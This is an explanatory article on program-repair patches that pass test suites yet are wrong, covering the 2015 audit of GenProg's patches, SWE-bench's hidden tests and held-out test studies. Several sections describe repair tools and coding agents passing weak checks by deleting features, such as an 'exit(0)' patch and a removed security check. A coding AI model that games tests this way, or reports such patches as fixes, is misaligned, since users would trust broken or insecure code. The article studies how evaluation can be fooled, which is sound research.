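# Program patches that pass the tests but are wrong: what audits of automated repair and coding agents have found

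## What passing the tests shows about a patch

Automated program repair systems take a program with a known bug and produce a patch, a change to the source code meant to remove the bug. GenProg, the best known of the early systems, did this for C programs by breeding and selecting variants of the code. Coding agents now do much of the same work. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a project's stored code), edits files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task.

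Researchers have mostly scored automated repair tools and coding agents by running the patched program against a test suite and counting the bug as fixed if every test passes. Since 2015, other researchers have rechecked such patches with further tests, reference programs and human reviewers, and have found many of them wrong. The number found wrong depends heavily on which patches they checked and on who or what judged them.

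### From a failing test to an accepted patch

A test runs some part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes test-based repair as starting from a buggy program and a suite in which some tests pass and at least one fails. The passing tests represent the behaviour to keep, and the failing test represents the bug. The repair system picks out the statements most likely to be at fault and changes them. Generate-and-validate systems produce many candidate patches this way, run the suite on each and keep those that pass. Other systems turn the tests into a logical constraint and use a solver to find code that satisfies it, so the result passes by construction. In both approaches, the tests are usually the system's only information about what the program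 should do.

A patch is *plausible* if it passes every test in the suite used to accept it. It is *correct* if it gives the intended behaviour on all legitimate inputs, tested or not. An *overfitting* patch is plausible but not correct. The term "overfitting" comes from machine learning. Smith, Barr and colleagues applied it to program repair in their 2015 paper *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, where they objected that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to make patches and to judge them.

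In symbols, let *D* be the set of all legitimate inputs and *T* the much smaller set of inputs that the tests use. Write *f*(*x*) for the intended output on input *x*, and *P′*(*x*) for the output of the patched program. If the tests' expected outputs are themselves right, then:

- *P′* is plausible when *P′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*;
- *P′* is correct when *P′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*;
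- *P′* is overfitting when it is plausible and *P′*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one *x* that is in *D* but not in *T*.

### Three patches for February

Suppose a function should return the number of days in February for a given year, but it always returns 28. Its test suite has two tests. The test for 2023 expects 28 and passes, while the test for 2024 expects 29 and fails. A repair system proposes three patches, which differ only in the condition for returning 29.

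A correct patch follows the Gregorian calendar, in which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. All three patches pass both tests. Telling them apart requires held-out tests, which the repair system neither saw nor received results from while making the patch. Here, the held-out tests check the years 1900, 2000 and 2028.

| The function returns 29 when the year | 2023 and 2024 | 1900 (should be 28) | 2000 (should be 29) | 2028 (should be 29) | Held-out score |
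|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is 2024 | both pass | 28, right | 28, wrong | 28, wrong | 1 of 3 |
| is divisible by 4 | both pass | 29, wrong | 29, right | 29, right | 2 of 3 |
| satisfies the full rule with 100 and 400 | both pass | 28, right | 29, right | 29, right | 3 of 3 |

A held-out score describes a patch on a particular sample of inputs, and a different sample can give a very different score for the same patch. Over the 400 years from 2001 to 2400, a full cycle of the calendar, the original function is right in 303. Special-casing 2024 raises that to 304. Testing divisibility by 4 raises it to 397, since it fails only in 2100, 2200 and 2300. That patch is right more than 99 per cent of the time but scores two out of three on the held-out years, because they were chosen with the awkward cases in mind. On 2025, 2026 and 2028, it would have scored three out of three.

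The two wrong patches are also wrong in different ways. Yu and colleagues divide the legitimate inputs into those the original program handles incorrectly, *I*<sub>bug</sub>, and those it handles correctly, *I*<sub>correct</sub>. For the February function, the first set is the leap years and the second is all other years. A patch fixes the bug *incompletely* if it repairs only some members of *I*<sub>bug</sub>, as the special case for 2024 does. It introduces a *regression* if it breaks some member of *I*<sub>correct</sub>. The divisibility test repairs every leap year but breaks 1900, which the unpatched function got right. A patch that returns 29 when the year is divisible by 8 has both faults. It would also pass the two visible tests, but it misses 2028 and breaks 2200. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report both faults in current models' security patches from 2026 (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability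 Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by the software company 1Password).

Regressions are much easier to catch automatically than incomplete fixes, because the old program is a usable guide to behaviour that should stay the same but not to behaviour that should change. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they added machine-generated tests to Nopol, a Java repair system, and tried it on 224 bugs. Their test generator filled in each expected output by running the buggy program. For the February function, such a generator would produce a test expecting 28 for 1900, which the divisibility patch fails, but it would just as readily produce a test expecting 28 for 2028, which treats the bug as correct behaviour. Their method tried to remove tests that preserved the bug by discarding any that contradicted the human-written suite. It reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where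 they arose, but did very little for incomplete fixes.

### Wrong verdicts in both directions

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides what the right output is. It may be an assertion in a test, a reference program, a written specification or a person. An oracle can err by passing a wrong patch (*false acceptance*), as the two February tests do twice, or by failing a correct one (*false rejection*). If the suite for February also called a helper function named `is_leap_year`, it would fail any patch that put the full rule directly into the original function, even though the calendar would work the same for its users. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the value of a pass therefore depends on whether the expected outcomes are valid and what environment the tests ran in, as well as on how much behaviour the suite covers.

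False acceptance can be measured as a share of the wrong patches or as a share of the patches that pass, and the two are easily confused. Suppose the repair system had tried 1,000 candidate patches for February, of which 999 were wrong, and the suite had accepted the correct one and two of the wrong ones. The suite would have accepted only 0.2 per cent of the wrong patches, but 67 per cent of the patches it accepted would be wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust a patch that has passed needs the second figure, which can be high even when the first is very low.

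### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from one benchmark, *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed test files. After further filtering, 2,294 tasks remained. For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. It does not see the developers' own fix (the *reference patch*) or the tests that will decide the result.

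Those tests come in two groups. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterward, so they check whether the bug is gone. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after, so they check for regressions. A task counts as resolved only if the patch passes every test in both groups, and the share of tasks resolved is the system's *resolution rate*. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a half-finished fix and a fix that breaks something else both count as failures.

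This standard is strict about the behaviour the tests cover but doesn't check anything else. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and Jimenez and colleagues report that 40 per cent have two or more. In the other 60 per cent, only one test checks that the bug is fixed, though it may contain several assertions. Regressions are tested more heavily, with a median of 51 further tests per task, but these come only from the test files that the original pull request touched.

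A classical repair system like GenProg uses the accepting tests to search for a patch, so it can produce code shaped by those tests. An agent on SWE-bench does not see the tests, so it cannot fit its code to them, at least if its training data did not include the solution. When its wrong patch passes, it is usually because the agent misread an ambiguous issue or overlooked a case, and no test covered the error. Such a patch is still overfitting by the definition above, but hiding the tests does not prevent this kind of failure.

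Several of the later audits use SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of the benchmark released in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers assigned to each. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 on either question. The screening removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks reviewed, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified.

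Both of the rated questions concern false rejection. Tests weak enough to pass a wrong patch came up only in a free-form box for other problems. "Verified" therefore means only that developers judged the task fair to the model. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks are faulty, but still warned that reported scores might be too high, because a passing patch can introduce bugs that no test covers.

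The screening did not eliminate false rejection either. One Verified task asks for a diagram tool to show Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February, both because of such tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its reference entry, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but by July it had found tests there that reject working code and others that let incomplete code through, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding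 test is broken*.

### Whether any checker could settle the matter

Al-Bataineh (2026), in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, argues that no amount of engineering, including better tests, can eliminate overfitting altogether. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain property in what they compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Giving the right output on every input is such a property, so no general procedure can always determine whether a patched program is correct, and neither can a finite test suite. Al-Bataineh concludes that without a full specification, tests are only a partial oracle and overfitting is built into the problem.

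One of his examples has a loop that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this loop stops for every starting number, and an automatic termination prover returned "unknown". A patched program containing the loop can still pass its tests.

The theorem is sound, but it explains less about overfitting than the paper's title implies. The February function has no loop, and a calendar program might accept only the years 1 to 9999, so one could check every year. Al-Bataineh lists finite domains and loop-free code among the cases where correctness is decidable, yet the February patch still overfitted, because the repair system had no information about century years. Checking all 9,999 years would help only someone who already had the 9,999 right answers. A missing specification and an undecidable property are separate obstacles,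 and for small everyday patches the missing specification seems to be the one that causes overfitting.

Undecidability concerns a single procedure that must work for all programs, but people do prove particular programs correct. Given a specification, a cautious checker could accept only patches that it can prove right. It would then never accept a wrong patch, but it would reject some correct ones whose proofs it could not find. The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and makes neither error on any program. Al-Bataineh himself says that overfitting can be reduced and that repair tools remain useful. He proposes reporting, next to the pass rate, the proportion of the input domain that nobody has verified. That would show how much remains unchecked, but it would not separate correct patches from wrong ones. After the two visible tests, 398 of the 400 years from 2001 to 2400 are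 unverified for all three February patches, including the correct one.

The theorem also doesn't establish what share of plausible patches are wrong. It is as consistent with 1% as with 90%, and only examining actual patches can show which is closer.

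## The 2015 re-examination of GenProg's patches

In 2012, GenProg's developers, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that the tool had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source C programs. Other researchers cited the figure as evidence that automated repair worked on large software. The eight programs totaled 5.1 million lines of code and included the PHP and Python interpreters and libtiff, a library for reading and writing image files. A successful repair took 96 minutes on rented cloud machines and cost $7.32 on average. The work won a bronze award at the 2012 "Humies", a competition for results from evolutionary computing that rival human work (SIGEVO, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair*, 2014).

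Two later systems built on GenProg's benchmark and testing code. RSRepair replaced the genetic search with a random one, and its developers reported fixes for all 24 bugs they tried, which came from GenProg's 55. AE came from GenProg's own group in 2013. *Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair*, by Weimer, Fry and Forrest, describes how AE tries every possible single edit except those it can show to be equivalent to one already tried. AE's published archive contains patches for 54 of the 105 bugs, although the table in the paper adds up to 53.

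### How GenProg makes and scores candidates

A GenProg patch is a list of edits, each of which deletes a whole statement, replaces it or inserts another before it. GenProg copies the code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program rather than writing new code, on the theory that a program with a mistake in one place often does the same thing correctly in another. It uses weights to concentrate its edits on suspicious statements. A statement that only failing tests reach gets a weight of 1, one that passing tests also reach gets 0.1, and one that no test reaches gets 0.

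The search starts with 40 random patches. In each generation, GenProg selects high-scoring patches as parents, mixes the edit lists of each pair and makes a further random edit to every patch. A patch's score is the number of tests it passes, with the tests that expose the bug counting double. To save time, GenProg computes the score on the bug-exposing tests and a random tenth of the others, and runs the full suite only on patches that pass all of these. The search stops when a patch passes the full suite, or after ten generations or 12 hours. Le Goues and colleagues ran ten searches per bug, each with a different random seed.

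The 55 fixes were therefore only as trustworthy as the test suites and the code that ran them. Le Goues and colleagues had not inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand. They discussed two repairs in detail and concluded that GenProg's repairs are "often functionally equivalent to the human patches".

### How the audit worked

Three years later, four researchers at MIT checked that conclusion in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015). They could do this because the patches and the testing code were public. They also wanted to include PAR, another prominent system, but could not get its patches from its developers despite repeated requests.

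The re-examination covered all 414 patches in GenProg's archive, all 54 from AE and 120 from RSRepair, the first five for each of its 24 bugs. The researchers applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the original test suite and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Every patch should have produced correct outputs, since the systems were supposed to have accepted only patches that passed those same tests, but 304 of GenProg's 414 did not.

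Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible only if the patched program produces the correct output for every test input. This is stricter than requiring the patch to pass the tests, because some of the tests didn't check the output. A patch that ruined an image but let the program exit normally could pass such a test, but they counted it as implausible.

The researchers then read each plausible patch in context and judged whether it fixed the bug. They could consult the source code, the project history and the developers' corrected version. They labelled every patch either correct or incorrect, and describe no procedure for settling disagreements. They considered the right behaviour clear for every bug in the set, so they thought disagreements were unlikely.

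For each plausible patch they judged wrong, Qi et al. wrote a new test that it failed. The patches they judged correct were the only ones that behaved the same as the developers' versions, which gave the right output on the new tests.

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
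| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The negative verdicts are unusually reliable because anyone can run a wrong patch on the new test that exposes it and see the failure. This matters because two of the four researchers, Long and Rinard, were developing rival repair systems at the time. The positive verdicts rest on reasoning about the code and on agreement with the developers, who also make mistakes. Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 operating-system fixes in which 14 to 24 per cent were incorrect. But the audit found only 12 correct patches across the three systems, so such errors could not have changed its overall findings much.

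GenProg's failure rate depends on whether one counts patches or bugs. Of its 110 plausible patches, 105 (95 per cent) were wrong. Of the 18 bugs with a plausible patch, 16 (89 per cent) had no correct one. The first figure gives more weight to bugs for which GenProg produced plausible patches in many of its ten runs. Both figures cover only bugs with a plausible patch. Across the whole benchmark, GenProg correctly repaired 2 of 105 bugs.

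Qi and colleagues classed 36 of the 105 supposed bugs as deliberate changes to what the program does. Le Goues and colleagues had found the 105 by searching each project's history for versions that passed tests an earlier version had failed, which can happen when developers change a program's intended behavior as well as when they fix a bug. One of GenProg's two successes was among the 36. Python's developers had decided to drop support for two-digit years, and GenProg deleted the code that provided it. Excluding the 36 cases leaves 69 bugs, of which GenProg correctly repaired at most one.

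### Two faults in the testing code

All 304 of GenProg's implausible patches were for PHP or libtiff, and each program had its own fault.

PHP's developers had written their test script in PHP, so it needed a PHP interpreter to run. GenProg's harness, the code that runs the tests and reports the result to the search, used the interpreter that GenProg had just patched, so a patch that broke the interpreter could also break the script meant to detect the damage. The harness checked only the upper eight bits of the script's status code and accepted the patch if they were zero. Unix records a crash in the lower bits, so a script that crashed looked the same as one that had passed. A patch could also get through by making the script exit normally even though a test had failed. In the slides for their conference talk, Qi and colleagues give one accepted PHP patch as `main(){ exit(0); }`, which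 quits immediately without running anything.

For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, and did not check the image it produced. Qi and colleagues call such a test a *weak proxy* because it checks a property that may or may not accompany correct output. Libtiff's developers apparently wrote these scripts, while the GenProg team wrote the PHP harness.

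GenProg's archive contained 196 patches for PHP, of which 29 were plausible, and 155 for libtiff, of which 18 were. The remaining 167 for PHP and 137 for libtiff make up the 304 implausible patches. (The paper also gives 138 for PHP, apparently from subtracting the 29 twice, but only 167 agrees with its total.) AE and RSRepair inherited the same testing code. Only 5 of AE's 17 libtiff patches and 5 of RSRepair's 75 were plausible.

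The faults explain why GenProg's count fell from 55 bugs to 18, but they have little to do with the fall from 18 to 2. Repairing the harness alone would still have left the number of fixes overstated ninefold. The other six programs account for 63 GenProg patches. All were plausible, but only three were correct, and those three made the same change to Python.

### Why deleting code passes weak tests

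Most of the plausible patches removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or as inserting a single return or exit that skips the code after it. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. This was not always obvious from the patches, since several edits could together have the same effect as one deletion.

One of the libtiff bugs shows how a patch that deletes code can pass the tests. When a program calculates how much memory to reserve, the result can be too large for the machine's integer type and wrap around to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and may write past the end of it. Libtiff had a check for this overflow, but its developers had coded it incorrectly, so it sometimes fired when it shouldn't have. The test suite included a case where the check fired wrongly but none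 where it needed to fire, so removing the check gives the same test results as correcting it.

The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff (CVE-2006-2025). A remote attacker could use it to run code of their choice. Like the divisibility patch for February, these patches introduced a regression that no test covered.

Other patches did similar damage. One bug in the compiler fbc was an overly strict check against buffer overflows, and the patches removed it. A patch for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files. In each case, a test exercised the faulty part of a feature, and no other test used that feature. A human developer with the same test suite would rarely disable decompression to make a test pass, because they would know that gzip is supposed to decompress files.

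GenProg's earlier results had the same weakness. In a master's thesis, Qi (2015) examined the 11 patches from two 2009 GenProg papers and found that 9 were wrong. The two correct patches were for demonstration programs of under 30 lines. GenProg stopped a buffer-overflow attack on nullhttpd, a small web server, by making the server answer every POST request (the kind that submits a form) with an error. It fixed an infinite loop in the lookup tool `look` by making the tool exit before it printed anything. That patch passed because the expected output was blank in every test.

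Some deletions were less clearly wrong. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained a setting it did not recognise, and the patches deleted the code that stopped it. The developers' fix instead added support for the new settings. Qi and colleagues counted the deletion as wrong but acknowledged that it keeps the server running, much as programmers often switch off internal checks in released software. Both of GenProg's correct repairs were also deletions, one of the two-digit-year code in Python and the other of an obsolete check in PHP. Only one correct repair reused code in the way GenProg's designers had intended. It came from AE, which fixed PHP's handling of web addresses containing question marks by copying an existing `if` statement to another place.

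The deletions also cast doubt on research that had assumed the patches were fixes. Weimer and colleagues had wondered why GenProg could use simple patches where people had needed complex ones. Qi and colleagues answered that most of the simple patches didn't fix the bugs. An earlier study by Fry, Landau and Weimer had found that people could maintain code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues pointed out that this is less surprising if the patches mostly remove code, and that the study gave no sign that any participant noticed the patches were wrong.

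### Kali, a repair system that can only remove

If deletion accounted for nearly all of the plausible patches, a system that only performed deletions should do about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a system, called Kali, which can make an `if` statement always take the same branch, insert a return, or remove a statement.

Kali first ranks the program's statements by suspicion, favouring those executed by more of the failing tests, then those executed by fewer of the passing tests, then those that run late in the failing tests. It takes the top 500 and tries all its changes to `if` conditions, then the returns, then the removals. This produced fewer than 1,700 candidates for each bug where Kali found a patch.

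Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3. AE had the same totals, and GenProg had 18 and 2. Two of Kali's three correct patches were the Python and PHP deletions that the other systems had also found. The third was for a PHP bug that neither GenProg nor AE had patched. The code for joining two strings mishandled an empty first string, and Kali's patch forced one branch of an `if`, which had the same effect as the developers' fix.

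Kali and GenProg did not run under the same conditions. GenProg had used the faulty testing code, which could have ended a search at a useless patch before it found a better one. Kali used the repaired code, which still did not fully check libtiff's images, so the researchers inspected Kali's libtiff results by hand and discarded seven patches. Kali's task was harder in another way, because it searched the whole program, while GenProg had to be told which source file to change.

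Kali is best understood as a control. Qi and colleagues did not recommend it for producing fixes, since 24 of its 27 plausible results were wrong. But it matched or beat systems that used genetic search or reused existing code, though it did neither. On this benchmark, the more elaborate methods showed no sign of contributing anything beyond deletion, apart from AE's single repair by copying.

### Re-running GenProg with stronger tests

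One possible defence of GenProg was that weak tests were its only problem. Its search stops at the first patch that passes the tests, even if that patch is wrong, so a stricter suite might make it continue until it finds a correct one.

Qi and colleagues repaired the testing code and added the new tests that had exposed GenProg's plausible but wrong patches. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch, with the same bug and the same random seed. The repeat runs produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for one bug in libtiff and one in lighttpd. The researchers wrote two more tests to catch these patches and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches.

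The result also bears on the uneven comparison with Kali. For the 37 bugs where GenProg had only implausible patches, the researchers had no plausible GenProg patches to write new tests against, so the repeat runs in effect used the original suite with its checking repaired. GenProg found no patch that passed, so the faulty harness does not seem to have kept it from finding passing patches with the same seeds.

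Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg could not construct the correct patches. Long and Rinard's system SPR, which can make a richer set of changes, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could construct only three of those patches. Copying existing code limits what a system can write. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Martinez and colleagues of more than 7,000 developer commits, in which only 3 to 17 per cent could have been assembled entirely from lines already in the program.

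The second explanation is that GenProg's score gives the search almost no guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test. If 100 other tests pass and the failing test counts double, the unpatched program scores 100 and a plausible patch scores 102. A patch that is most of the way to a correct fix but still fails that test scores at most 100, the same as a patch that adds a harmless line somewhere irrelevant. Genetic search works by building on partial successes, but this score doesn't distinguish them from irrelevant changes. RSRepair's developers had indeed reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg did, but their comparison used the faulty harness, so it mostly measured how quickly each system found something that the harness would accept.

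Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for the first is stronger. If GenProg could construct only three of SPR's 20 correct patches, and GenProg found correct patches for two bugs and AE for three, a better search would have had few more to find. This doesn't settle the question, because there may have been other correct patches that GenProg could construct and SPR could not.

The paper concludes that stronger test suites "do not help GenProg produce correct patches". They did stop it from producing wrong ones, which spares developers from reviewing them, but this took a lot of work. The researchers wrote the new tests after seeing the wrong patches, and the first round still let 13 of them through. A project that had to write its tests in advance would probably miss more.

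### Replies and later reputation

GenProg's developers had a chance to respond before publication. Weimer commented on a draft, and Le Goues corresponded with Qi and colleagues about the libtiff scripts. Qi and colleagues' first technical report attributed the implausible patches to "experimental error", but their May 2015 version refers to errors in the patch evaluation infrastructure.

Qi and colleagues understood that the GenProg group knew about the faults and was correcting them in ManyBugs, its new benchmark of C bugs. When the audit went to press, the group had fixed the error that let a crashed PHP script count as a pass, but the patched interpreter still ran its own tests, and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code. Anyone who used the benchmark in that state could have repeated the original mistake.

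Another defence is that a wrong patch can still help whoever has to fix the bug. Le Goues and colleagues made this point in 2012, saying that developers must inspect the patches and citing evidence that even incorrect ones reduce the time needed to deal with a bug. The audit's findings partly support this. Of Kali's 24 wrong patches, 13 changed a line that the developers had also changed, and five more were in the same function. Another five were in a different function but touched something connected to the developers' fix, such as a shared value. Only the lighttpd configuration patch seemed to offer no useful information.

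These figures show that the patches were often in the right place. The audit did not test whether they would help developers work faster, or compare them with a plain list of suspicious statements, which Kali has to compute anyway before it can start. The benefit also depends on the developer knowing that the patch only shows where to look, because someone who took the libtiff patch for a fix would have shipped a security hole.

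The audit covered one benchmark, and Qi and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to other programs or to better test suites. But GenProg's developers had chosen that benchmark as a large and unbiased sample. Qi and colleagues also cite a check of repair systems on Java bugs from the same year, in which examiners judged only 8 of 42 plausible patches undoubtedly correct, though that is a higher rate than GenProg's 5 of 110.

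Ten years later, Qi and colleagues received the most influential paper award from ISSTA, the software-testing conference where the study appeared. In the abstract for his award talk in June 2025, Long recalled that it began as a paper presenting a new repair algorithm, intended for a different conference, and that reviewers' comments turned it into a study of whether plausible patches are correct. He credited the study with changing how the field evaluates repair systems. The claim that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs is still on the project's website, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*.

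## Checking patches with tests the repair system never saw, in 2015 and 2025

Qi and colleagues found GenProg's wrong patches by reading them, then wrote tests to expose each one. This takes expert work on every patch, and deciding that a patch is correct still depends on judgement. Another method is to prepare two test suites for each program in advance, give one to the repair system and keep the other to check its patches. Smith and colleagues did this in 2015 for GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (later renamed RSRepair). Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues asked the same question about language models in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025).

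### Two test suites for the same homework

For their 2015 experiment, Smith and colleagues needed many bugs in programs small enough to test thoroughly in two independent ways. They found them in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, where about 200 students had written six programs, including one that finds the median of three numbers and one that turns a score into a grade. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and after each submission they saw only how many tests they had passed. The stored submissions contained 998 distinct buggy versions.

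The instructor had written the first suite from the assignment text, dividing the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and picking one input from each. It is called the *black-box* suite because the instructor wrote it without referring to any code. The second, *white-box* suite was based on the instructor's solution. A tool called KLEE analysed that program and generated inputs to exercise each of its branches, and the researchers added tests by hand for any branches it missed. Both suites are small, with 6 to 10 tests per program.

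In the main experiment, the repair tools received the black-box tests and tried to fix the 778 buggy versions that failed at least one of these tests and passed at least one. Each tool attempted every version 20 times with the full suite and 20 times with random subsets at each of three sizes (25, 50 and 75 per cent of the tests), for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a patch for 59.9 per cent of the bugs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1 per cent. All of these patches passed every test the tool had received. The researchers then ran the white-box suite on them.

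### Results on the held-out tests

The median GenProg patch passed 75.0 per cent of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. For TrpAutoRepair, the median was 75.0 per cent and the mean was 72.1 per cent. AE, which Smith and colleagues tried for completeness, had a median of 50.0 per cent and a mean of 64.2 per cent.

These figures are shares of tests passed, so they are not comparable with the finding that 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches for large programs were wrong. They do set a minimum for the share of wrong patches. If the median patch passed 75 per cent of the tests, at least half of the patches failed at least one test, and more could be wrong.

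A patch's score also means little without the score of the program it replaced, so Smith and colleagues compared each program's held-out results before and after repair. With TrpAutoRepair, the better a program had done on the visible tests before repair, the more likely its patch was to break held-out tests rather than fix them, because a nearly correct program has more working behaviour to break than faults to fix. GenProg's trend ran slightly the other way. Its patches tended to do net harm to programs that had started below 75 per cent on the visible tests, and barely improved the rest. GenProg's trend line therefore doesn't support the statement in the paper's summary that both tools repaired more than they broke in weak programs.

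### Two patches for the median of three numbers

The researchers also swapped the suites, using the white-box tests to guide the repair and the black-box tests to evaluate it. Both tools' patches did much worse, even though the white-box suite exercises every branch of the instructor's solution. The source of the tests affected the results more than anything else the study varied.

For example, one student's median program ended without returning an answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, guided by the white-box suite, produced several patches. One returns the third number in almost every case where the second is smaller than the first. Another, from a run with a different random seed, returns the third number only if none of the earlier conditions applied. The two suites together contain only four tests in which the second number is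 smaller than the first, and the original program and both patches pass all the others.

| Input | Suite | Right answer | Student's program | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | white-box | 1 | no answer | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | black-box | 6 | no answer | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | black-box | 6 | 6 | 8, wrong | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | black-box | 6 | 6 | 2, wrong | 6 |

With only one such test in the white-box suite, both patches pass it. Three different numbers can come in six orders. The student's program handles five of them and the first patch only four, so accepting that patch would make the program worse. The second patch is right for every input. (Smith and colleagues say that it keeps the student's faulty checks for equal numbers, but those checks are sound, because when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median.)

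The example also shows why coverage is a limited measure of a test suite. KLEE generated inputs to reach the branches of the instructor's program. A student's program and its patched version each divide the cases differently, so tests that reach every branch of one version may miss an important distinction in another.

### More tests, smaller patches and voting

Giving the tools a larger portion of the black-box suite improved their patches. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, though Smith and colleagues warn that none of the relationships they found was strong. They describe this as an effect of coverage, but they varied the number of tests.

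The researchers found no significant difference on either suite between GenProg's untrimmed patches and the versions it trims to the edits needed to pass the tests. Earlier work had claimed that trimming reduces overfitting, because a small change has less room for code that handles only the tested inputs. The finding fits the audit of GenProg's patches for large programs, where deleting a single statement was often enough to remove a feature.

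They also tried combining patches. When a tool had produced at least three for the same bug, they ran all of them on each input and took the most common output. This made no statistically significant difference for GenProg and a significant but negligible one for TrpAutoRepair. Patches made from the same tests seem to share too many mistakes for a vote to remove them.

### The students' own fixes

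Smith and colleagues used each student's final submission as the human fix for that student's buggy program. These submissions often failed held-out tests too, and the students' results did not differ significantly from either tool's, though they varied more. An earlier technical report by Smith and colleagues, on 956 bugs, had found that GenProg did slightly better than the students on average, a difference that was statistically significant. The published analysis no longer supports that claim.

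The comparison with students is a weak defence of the tools. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally good, and the students were beginners. The tools also worked from different information, since they had the tests but no description of the task, while the students had the description and saw only how many tests passed. A student whose program satisfied the grader but failed the held-out tests had probably misread the assignment or overlooked a case, as a coding agent does when its wrong patch passes SWE-bench's hidden tests.

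### Constraint-based repair and larger programs

GenProg and TrpAutoRepair make random edits and test them. *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (Le, Thung and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a more principled method, Angelix, overfits less. Angelix uses symbolic execution. It runs the program with an unknown in place of a suspicious expression's value and works out what that value must be for each test to pass. A solver then builds a new expression that gives the required values. If there are few tests, many wrong expressions will also give those values.

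On a subset of the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches failed at least one held-out test. On Codeflaws, a collection of programming-contest entries, 44 of 81 did. For Codeflaws, Angelix used the contestants' own tests, about three per program on average, and the held-out tests were the organisers' much larger suites.

Angelix was less sensitive to its test suite than the 2015 tools had been. On the student programs, 84 per cent of its patches overfitted when it used a quarter of the black-box suite, and 75 per cent did when it used the whole suite. With the KLEE tests, 73 per cent overfitted, so the origin of the tests made almost no difference. But when Le and colleagues replaced the solver inside Angelix with either of two others, about 95 per cent of the patches made from KLEE tests overfitted. Generated tests can evidently be adequate for one repair method and poor for another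 that differs in a single component.

The other doubt about the 2015 results was whether they would hold for programs other than homework. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues tested four systems on 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects. They wrote Java versions of GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, rebuilt PAR, and added a newer system, SimFix. The systems used the projects' own tests to guide repair. To create the held-out tests, the researchers ran a test generator on the developers' fixed version of each program and treated that version's outputs as correct. They kept only suites that ran every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80 per cent of the statements in the surrounding classes. This left 71 of the 106 bugs for which any system had found a patch, with a median of 648 held-out tests per bug.

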